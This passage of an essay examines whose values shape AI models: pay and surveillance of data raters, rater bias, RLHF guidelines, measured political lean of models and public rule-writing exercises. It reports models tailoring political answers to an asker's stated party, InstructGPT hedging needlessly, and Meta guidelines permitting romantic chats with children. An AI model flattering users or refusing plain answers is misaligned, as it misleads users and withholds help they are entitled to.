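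Developers buy much of this work from intermediaries. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, and its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale AI. The Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI, according to Arends (2026) in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*.

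Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed workers who train AI for six years. Outlier advertises maximum hourly rates of $180 for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Workers may earn much less. A Californian who sued Scale AI says it promised him $25 an hour and paid him a fraction of that.

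The advertised rates reflect a shift towards credentialed specialists. Posada describes platforms recruiting doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to write data, rank answers and check results. Cardiologists, for example, design complicated cases and review a model's reports on them. The intermediary Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. On such platforms, an AI interviewer assesses applicants' answers, cadence and enunciation. This could select for accent and class as well as knowledge, and so introduce confounders.

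Working conditions leave raters little time for moral reflection. Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte* reports that Outlier gives workers 20 minutes for a task and halves their pay, normally $20 an hour, if they take longer. A researcher who studied the platform said it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or about seven minutes a task with no breaks. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries alleging that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements.

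American workers have sued several of these companies for treating them as independent contractors. The Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes one suit, which alleges unpaid training and near-impossible time limits. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a similar case but denied breaking the law. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval.

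### Whether a rater's background changes the rating

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated posts for toxicity. Some posts contained anti-Black language, some were vulgar, and some were in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate those in African American English as toxic.

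These are associations, so they don't prove that the raters' beliefs caused their ratings. But the pattern can't come from some raters being stricter overall, because raters with the same traits tended to be more lenient towards one kind of post and harsher towards the other. A chatbot trained on such ratings could end up accepting insults and rejecting ordinary speech.

A company can detect this only if it records who gave each rating. *DICES Dataset* (2023) does this for ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations. It contains many ratings of each conversation, the raters' race, age and gender, and the full distribution of votes in each group. With such data, a developer can tell whether a 60–40 split runs along racial lines or is spread across all groups.

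A rater's background doesn't affect every judgement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people read each of many scenarios and chose between two actions, one of which displayed a particular trait. Every demographic group the researchers recorded chose that action about equally often. Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, and choosing how to behave in a scenario is a different task from judging a racial insult. Still, the result suggests that an unrepresentative pool of raters matters less for many everyday questions than for questions about race.

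Some ratings may not reflect anybody's values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or make one up from the wording and context. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was systematic rather than random, so a company that drops unreliable raters for quality control may also change what its model treats as harmful.

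### The case that raters set values

Raters have a good deal of discretion, even with detailed instructions. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, the rate they would have reached by agreeing completely on 46 per cent of comparisons and tossing a coin on the other 54 per cent. OpenAI's guidelines for its final evaluations covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in detail but left difficult trade-offs to the raters' best judgement. Anthropic gave its raters even more discretion in 2022. It mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not remove people for disagreeing.

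Much of the raters' discretion had little to do with morality. Only about 1 per cent of the questions in OpenAI's reward-model training data asked for a moral judgement, and about 7 per cent involved sensitive content. Raters spent far more time on stories, summaries and lists of ideas.

### The case that raters are instruments

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater could have. A rater can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about a community's opinions, or have authority to decide as a representative of the public. One way to tell which role a company has given its raters is to see what happens when they disagree with the designers. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them without giving a reason.

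OpenAI's 2022 raters mainly extended the designers' judgement, and the company admitted that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Its researchers wrote the instructions, chose raters partly for agreeing with them and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told the raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the change in priorities presumably came from the instructions and not from a change in the raters' own values.

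Instructions can also affect a model in ways nobody intended. When somebody asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

Some instructions reported in 2025 were openly about values, and contractors who followed them would have passed on somebody else's values. In February, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had told its raters, whom it calls tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In August, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved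 the document, which allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

Contractors also have good reason to apply the rules faithfully, because Outlier's terms allow it to close an account without notice and for any reason. This gives raters an interest bias of their own, towards whatever answer they expect a reviewer to approve.

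Screening raters for agreement with a company's researchers can remove disagreement before the work starts. Suppose most applicants agree with the researchers on 80 per cent of test items, but applicants from one community, who recognise insults the researchers miss, agree on only 65 per cent. A strict cut-off at 75 per cent would exclude that whole community, even though its members were right about the insults.

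The people who write the instructions and choose the raters therefore do most of the hidden work of setting the AI's values. Raters add their own bias where the instructions are vague or don't cover a case, and that bias can be harmful, as the ratings of African American English suggest. But nobody chose that bias, and the company could measure and correct it. Chalkidis similarly finds that raters have substantial discretion but that guidelines and training heavily "groom" how they use it.

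A company could give raters more control. The 3,603 people in five countries who contributed to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, were told to give their own opinions and not to follow an outside rubric. Even then, a developer decides how to combine the opinions and whether to train on them.

### Models that rate in place of people

Developers increasingly use models to produce the data that raters once supplied. According to Chalkidis, Meta said that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models, and the 2025 documents on GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain whether or how human ratings were used. Developers still need human raters for work that models can't yet judge reliably, which may explain why platforms now seek cardiologists.

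Replacing raters with models gives more influence to the people who write the principles. Coyne observes that raters often worked from thin criteria such as "avoid harmfulness", whereas Constitutional AI uses principles specific enough to contain some of the designers' own preferences. If human ratings helped train the rating model, though, its judgements may still reflect those raters' habits after the company has stopped hiring them.

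A model can rate a million answers without the fatigue or pay concerns that can affect human raters. Collecting a thousand ratings from the same model makes the labels more consistent but doesn't add another point of view.

### The demographic objection and people without standing

Estlund's objection applies to people who claim power because they know more. It doesn't apply directly to a freelancer who rates answers in Tagalog for at most $7.50 an hour, because she makes no such claim. She doesn't owe the public a justification for rules that she didn't write and could lose her work for ignoring.

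The objection does apply to a company that uses raters to support its own claim to judge well. OpenAI avoided this in 2022 by saying that it was not claiming its researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic, by contrast, has described its training methods as aligning Claude with "human values". If a company selects raters for agreeing with its staff, having many raters does not answer the complaint that the staff are unrepresentative. Coyne warns that companies may appear to share responsibility with raters while keeping control.

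Raters could have a better claim to set AI values if companies chose them differently. Coyne compares a random, representative group of raters to a small legislature, and borrows Estlund's idea that people should accept a jury's verdict partly because its members were chosen at random. Today's raters are not a random sample, and they cannot overrule the company.

Raters can make a model worse even without authority. Under the earlier rule, experts judge better than the public only if their gain from competence exceeds the extra harm from their blind spots. Companies have mostly not hired general raters for moral competence, so that gain is probably close to zero. Whether raters judge better or worse than the public would then depend on whether harmful blind spots are less or more common among them. Raters from Manila or Nairobi might notice things that both the staff and American voters overlook,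 provided that the instructions let them say so.

The objection applies more directly as companies move to specialist raters, because they hire doctors and lawyers for what they know. A cardiologist's knowledge is a good reason to trust her on whether a report interprets a heart scan correctly, but a much weaker reason to trust her on how bluntly the report should tell a patient that further treatment is pointless. When she ranks one report above another, the reward model is trained on a single preference that combines both judgements.

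## Whether the values of staff and raters show up in the models

The preferences of a cardiologist or a policy team matter to the demographic objection only if they change what the model does. Training could preserve those preferences, exaggerate them, or let everything else the model has learned outweigh them. Researchers have looked for an effect by asking models questions from opinion polls. Two companies have also asked members of the public for rules and compared the results with their own rules.

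### Whose answers the models of 2023 resembled

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models made by OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers and W is the average number of steps along the scale that one set of answers would have to move to match the other.

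Suppose people divide evenly among four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model always picks the second. A quarter of the people give the same answer as the model, half are one step away and a quarter are two steps away, so W is 1 and the score is 0.67. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models.

| Group of Americans | davinci, trained only on text | text-davinci-003, also trained on human feedback |
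|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The text-only model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the model trained on feedback was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. The second model was also less like every group in the table than the first, partly because it typically gave more than 99 per cent probability to a single answer, while real groups are divided. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99 per cent. One would expect this exaggeration when training maximises a score learned from majority preferences.

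Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described in 2022, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated for its commercial models. OpenAI's two models were also trained on different text. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including those trained without human raters, so a shortage of older raters can't fully explain the poor match. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its text-only models, which suggests that human feedback doesn't inevitably make a model more liberal. Even OpenAI's liberal-leaning models matched conservatives on religion.

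### How the asker changes the answer

Left-leaning answers are now common across developers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions. On the 293 questions that most divided the parties, the figure was 75 to 82 per cent.

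Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 most partisan questions and added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 per cent. Claiming to be a university researcher made little difference. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models respond to a bare survey question as if a left-leaning academic had asked it. When told to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear, without being told who was asking, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time.

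This explanation may be partly right, but the evidence for it is indirect. A model that already leans left has more room to move right than further left, and that alone would produce much of the difference between the answers the two askers get. The tendency that produces a model's answers might also produce its guess about what the asker wants. The experiment does show that a user who reveals nothing will get left-leaning answers on many questions, and that a user who mentions being a Republican may not.

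Models' habit of agreeing with users may come from raters, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If so, raters have changed the models without passing on their politics, because liberals and conservatives both like being agreed with.

The wording of a question also affects the models' answers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When they replaced one side's term with the other side's and left the rest of the question unchanged, closed models switched sides in 4.2 per cent of the matched pairs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched in 16.9 per cent. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried 300 combinations of language, phrasing and answer format on eight models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.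 Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the scores changed considerably with these choices, so a score from a single set-up is unreliable.

American surveys can't show how far a model's values are from those of people in Lagos or Jakarta. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with national survey data and found that the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought them closer to that country's answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. Asking in the local language may not be enough, since Chatterjee found that changing the language shifted the scores but didn't bring out a distinct cultural way of reasoning.

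### What counts as neutral

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), participants compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. People rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

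This method uses realistic questions and doesn't depend on a company's own definition of bias. But people can also see a slant in an accurate statement that helps one party.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) judges the company's models by its own rules. Staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias, though that is partly because few conversations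 are about politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether models treat both political sides equally. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that differ only in political side, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. The conditions weren't identical, since Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

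The graders also disagreed about what even-handed means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. The difference was largest for Llama 4.

A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still answer most Pew questions like a Democrat, because writing two equally good essays is different from choosing an answer to a poll. Treating both sides equally is a sensible standard for a wealth tax but a poor one for whether vaccines cause autism, so the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have to decide which questions are open. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on issues where "reasonable people can disagree", but two people who accept this rule could disagree about whether it covers transgender athletes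 or the causes of climate change.

Government pressure also affects what companies call neutral. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were steering their models to meet the government's demands, though it acknowledged that Anthropic hadn't said so. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, before that administration took office. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* observes that the administration wants AI "free from ideological bias" but doesn't say how to define or measure that bias, leaving technology executives to decide.

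### Where the lean could come from

Liberal staff passing on their politics could make a model lean left, but so could several other causes. The text a model learns from may lean left. Raters may reward left-leaning answers, or a polite and cautious style that happens to sound liberal. The written guidelines may favor one side, and a company may choose a political tone for commercial or legal reasons.

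Comparing models from companies with very different staff helps to separate these causes. DeepSeek's employees in China presumably don't share the politics of Anthropic's or OpenAI's employees, but on one of the tests Törnberg and Schimmel used, DeepSeek-R1 tied with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for furthest left. Several of the models Chatterjee found to lean left came from Alibaba. This suggests that much of the lean comes from something the companies share, such as English-language text from the internet. The lean could also spread if one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

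*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that larger models gave more libertarian-left answers. If a developer uses the same guidelines and raters for a small model and a large one, the difference between them can't come from the staff's politics alone. The larger model may learn more from its training text, though it may also learn more from its raters.

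Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open-weight ones. The gap could reflect company decisions, since closed models often get more training after their initial training on text, but closed models may also be larger. The study also found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Models that simply applied a left-leaning reader's viewpoint would be expected to label those articles right-leaning.

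Companies can quickly change a model's political lean, and so offset at least some of whatever staff or raters pass on by accident. Westwood and colleagues found that people saw a model's answers as more neutral when it had instructions to take a neutral stance. Anthropic says such standing instructions can make a substantial difference to Claude. OpenAI reduced its models' bias scores from one generation to the next, probably without much change in its staff's politics.

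A developer could separate the raters' influence from that of the guidelines with one experiment. It would hire a pool of liberal raters and a pool of conservative raters with similar education. Half of each pool would follow guidelines written by liberals, and the other half would follow guidelines written by conservatives. Training the same text-only model separately on each of the four groups' ratings would produce four models to poll.

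A developer could test this by training four copies of one model, with liberal and conservative raters each using two different sets of guidelines. If the models' lean matched their raters' politics, the raters would be the cause. If it followed the guidelines, it would come from the people who wrote them. If all four leaned left by the same amount, the most likely source would be the text the model was first trained on. No developer appears to have published such an experiment. It would also help if lab staff anonymously answered the same Pew questions as the models and the public, because nobody can now say whether models resemble the staff more than they resemble other educated Americans.

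### Rules written by the public

A more direct approach is to ask the public for rules and compare them with those staff wrote. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, took part. They used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own.

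Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the ideas in a constitution written by the public overlapped with those in the company's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each version and found that the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. This suggests that staff expertise wasn't essential for writing workable rules, but experts still ran the process, choosing how to combine the votes and turn them into training data.

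Anthropic adopted little of the public's text. In March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 questions, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

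The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5 had also learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with the participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI admits that this probably influenced the rankings. OpenAI also chose the questions and generated the answers, so participants could rank only the answers it gave them.

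OpenAI's staff decided which suggestions to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of mass manipulation and postponed a decision on erotica. It didn't ask participants whether its final wording matched what they had meant.

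In January 2026 OpenAI published more responses from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers, producing about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. When 982 people later ranked new answers to some of those questions, they preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time. The GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested met more than half of the criteria on average. An internal version that complied with harmful requests more often scored lowest.

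The criteria show that a summary of public opinion can hide disagreement. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to give only those advantages, with no moral commentary, while others wanted it to point out men's power over women. The short version of the criteria called for a neutral tone but also some discussion of gender equality, so it favoured the second group. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

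In another question, a parent wanted help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay. One of the chosen criteria was that the model should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate. Many parents in Senegal and parts of the United States would object to this criterion as strongly as they might to a rule written in San Francisco. The participants were also a selected group, since they were volunteers who could read English and had the time to take part.

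### Different from the public, or wrong

Differences between a model and the public don't show that the model's values are bad. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that matched public opinion perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices. Their test measures only how similar the model's answers are to the public's, so it can't show whose answers are right.

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages shows why the distinction matters. Participants compared answers to one question at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million different messages to a million voters. Staff may have rejected the majority's preference because they knew something relevant, as a defender of expert rule would hope, or because they wanted to avoid a scandal. Finding out which requires examining the argument about manipulation, which outsiders can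 do without knowing anything about the staff.

A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other is failing its users whichever side is right. This is a good reason to take Llama 4's score of 66 per cent seriously, even though the graders disagreed about some of the pairs. A model that gives a false answer about vaccines is wrong even if most of the public believes the answer. But tests of even-handedness and accuracy cannot settle what the parent in the CoVal example should hear, because people disagree about the values involved.

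There is therefore stronger evidence that staff decisions affect the models than that staff politics do. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a model's instructions or training, the model's political behaviour changes measurably. Raters probably have some influence too, as the toxicity ratings suggest. But nobody has shown that a model leans left because its developer's employees do, and the Chinese models are a strong reason to doubt that this is the main cause. A critic making the demographic objection would do better to start with a particular decision, such as which questions a company treats as open, than with a model's score on a political test.

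## The biases of democratic publics

A critic who shows that the outlook of OpenAI's staff has distorted one of the model's rules still hasn't shown that the public would have written a better one. Estlund, Ingham and Wiens all concede that their arguments don't show that voters as a whole are wiser. Supporters of expert rule build on this concession by replying that the public has biases too, so the staff's biases count against them only if the public's are no worse.

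The rule for comparing experts with other people can include this reply. In the earlier example, a blind spot left the experts 2 points behind everyone else. Now suppose that a prejudice lowers accuracy by 15 points and affects half the public but only a fifth of the experts. It lowers the public's average accuracy by 7.5 points and the experts' by 3, so the experts end up 2.5 points ahead. Although the prejudice does less harm than the experts' blind spot and is less unevenly spread, it reverses the result.

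### Who turns out to vote

Critics of epistocracy object that it would produce an electorate whiter, richer and more male than the population. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan answers that real electorates are already skewed this way, because advantaged people vote at higher rates than disadvantaged people, even where voting is compulsory. A rich white Australian and a poor black Australian have equal votes in law, but the rich have more influence as a group.

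Brennan gives no figures in that post, but American data support him on education. In the US Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 election, more than three-quarters of citizens with a bachelor's degree said they had voted, compared with about half of those who had only finished high school. He is wrong about sex in the United States, where women have voted at a higher rate than men in every presidential election since 1980.

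He also ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give to advantaged people. His idea of simulating a fully informed electorate ranks first, followed by the lottery that picks and trains voters. Ordinary democracy is in the middle, with compulsory voting ahead of voluntary voting. Mill's extra votes and a suffrage restricted to the knowledgeable come last.

AI companies do badly by the same measure. Having a group of employees approve a model's rules most resembles restricted suffrage, the worst system on Brennan's list. College graduates cast about four in ten votes in the 2024 presidential election, but they get 91 per cent of AI jobs. Uneven turnout is a better reason to make voting easier than to prefer a far less representative group. It also doesn't show that voters judge badly.

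### Systematic mistakes

Ignorance alone may do little harm in a large electorate. If nine in ten voters know nothing about two policies and choose between them by coin toss, they split about evenly, and the informed tenth decides the result. Biased voters' errors don't cancel out, because they lean in the same direction.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that voters are "worse than ignorant" and attributes four biases to them. They underestimate how well markets turn private greed to public benefit and how much a country gains from dealing with foreigners. They also judge prosperity by jobs rather than production, and they are too pessimistic about the economy. His evidence comes from a 1996 survey that put the same questions to economists and the American public. Robin Hanson, a colleague of Caplan's, writes in *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*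 that the two groups still disagree after corrections for economists' incomes and ideology.

These corrections resemble the demographic correction that Estlund discusses, and they leave the same doubt, since whatever attracts people to economics might also make them more favourable to markets before they study it. If the economists are wrong, Caplan's comparison does not show that the public is biased. *Voter rationality and democratic government* (2008) raises a different difficulty, which is that the biases "disappear" if one asks whether voters oppose harmful policies rather than whether they oppose them as strongly as economists do. In absolute terms, voters support free trade.

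The public is much more likely than AI experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Caplan would presumably see this as another bias. A public with this bias might forbid a model to do useful work that competes with translators. But economists' evidence about earlier machines doesn't settle what AI will do, so the public could be biased about technology and still be right about AI.

Swiss citizenship votes provide evidence of public bias that doesn't rely on experts' opinions. Some Swiss towns used to let residents vote on each immigrant's application for citizenship. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that the share of "no" votes was about 40 per cent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer parts of Europe. Court rulings then forced many towns to hand the decision to their elected councils. Approvals rose by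 about 60 per cent, and by more for the most marginalised groups. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute the rise to councillors, unlike voters, having to give reasons for rejections that a court could review.

When a prejudice is widespread, adding voters can make majority decisions less accurate. Suppose that 60 per cent of citizens are prejudiced and judge immigrants' applications correctly 30 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 70 per cent of the time. A citizen picked at random would be right 46 per cent of the time, but a majority of a million such citizens, judging independently, would almost always be wrong. The jury theorem counts against democracy whenever the average voter is right less than half the time.

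Voters also neglect people who aren't born yet. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Animals can't vote either, and in 2022 about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. But Californians voted by a similar margin in 2018 to require more space for farm animals. Ethicists and effective altruists hold stricter opinions on meat than most people, so a panel of voters might well give animals less weight than lab staff or their advisers would.

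### Whose life a car should spare

The largest study of what the public wants from a machine in a moral dilemma, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player chooses who dies. The researchers varied nine features of each accident, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, and collected almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. For each feature, they calculated how much likelier players were to spare one kind of victim than the other, averaging over everything else that varied.

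Players spared the young over the old about three times in four, a gap of 49 percentage points. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The preference for high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* quotes transport researcher Noah Goodall, who calls some of the choices unethical, such as sparing dogs over criminals. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between victims by age or other personal features.

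Rebalancing the sample wouldn't have removed these preferences. Nearly half a million players gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these traits divided players into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example. The players were volunteers, so Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what societies want.

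The players may not have wanted cars to discriminate at all, since the game made them choose. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put similar questions to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did. In another of their studies, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used them.

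In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the equal option sounded attractive partly because it was the only one without the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray reworded it, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, though it remained above 84 per cent for sex, fitness and status. The reply also reports the answers of 585,531 players who could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most still favoured the young. On social status, players who had favoured executives in the game mostly moved to the midpoint.

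People may therefore discriminate when choosing between two victims but reject the same discrimination as a rule. Developers train reward models on choices between two answers, so ratings from a perfectly representative public could teach a model to favor high-status people even when the same public would vote against a rule favoring them. How biased the public is depends partly on whether a company asks it to pick between answers or to approve a rule.

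### Surveys about disfavoured groups

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make the broadest charge against the public and oppose training AI to match people's aggregated preferences. They cite surveys in which about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Majorities in much of Africa and the Middle East reject homosexuality, and Kazeev and Phan count well over two billion adults in countries where most people do. Majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support the death penalty for leaving Islam. Kazeev and Phan argue that a model that matched the world's opinions would have to enforce such norms where they prevail.

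The two billion include everyone in those countries who disagrees with the majority. Some of the other figures describe how people think their society works, not what they value. For example, 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but someone can believe this and still object to it. None of the surveys asked what an AI system should do, and as with the self-driving cars, people may not want a machine to act on all their prejudices.

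Kazeev and Phan would instead hold models to standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers. These standards exclude false claims about gay people, but it is less clear that they exclude anti-gay attitudes. Requiring lawfulness may even favour those attitudes, since 67 countries criminalise consensual gay sex. Kazeev and Phan say they value predictable law, not every statute, but then somebody has to judge which statutes are unjust.

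*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports what 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans wanted from the moderation of AI output, including measures to reduce bias. Political ideology, sex and attitudes to free speech all affected their answers, though differently in each country. People therefore disagree along political lines about how far a model should go to correct bias, and an election that changed the majority could change the answer. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a model can reflect majority values and still impose serious burdens on minorities. A minority could have the same complaint about rules that most voters had approved as about rules written in San Francisco.

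### Gibbons's argument from symmetrical doubt

In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (Episteme, 2025), Adam Gibbons turns the demographic objection against its supporters, arguing that among voters, too, a trait that improves judgement may come with one that damages it. People may care about their own interests, which is a reason to give everyone a vote, but they may not know which candidate would serve those interests. A large electorate may contain more points of view than a small panel, but it may also be polarised.

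He infers that doubt favours keeping whatever arrangement people already have. Citizens of a democracy have no reason to expect better decisions from an epistocracy, and citizens of an epistocracy would have no reason to expect better decisions from a democracy, so neither group has that reason to switch. This applies to real countries, because every democracy leaves some decisions to experts or officials, in institutions such as courts, central banks and the civil service. The same doubt counts against some reforms that would keep democracy but change who has influence. Giving young people extra votes, for example, might protect the future, because they will live in it, or might produce worse decisions, because they are less mature.

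Gibbons restricts his conclusion to arguments that a reform would improve decisions, so people can still support a reform because justice demands it. He recognises that the restriction matters, because opponents of women's suffrage also claimed that the new voters had traits that made them unfit, and he thinks such claims are hard to refute decisively. Mill argued that excluding women was unjust and that it held back human improvement, but in Gibbons's view only the argument from justice was secure.

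Gibbons's conclusion is too strong in the same way as Ingham and Wiens's, because doubt about unknown traits makes a reform's benefit uncertain but doesn't remove it. People can also try a reform on a small scale and reverse it if it goes badly. Gibbons accepts that they may learn afterwards whether a reform worked, which gives them a reason to run a trial.

### Companies or governments as the existing authority

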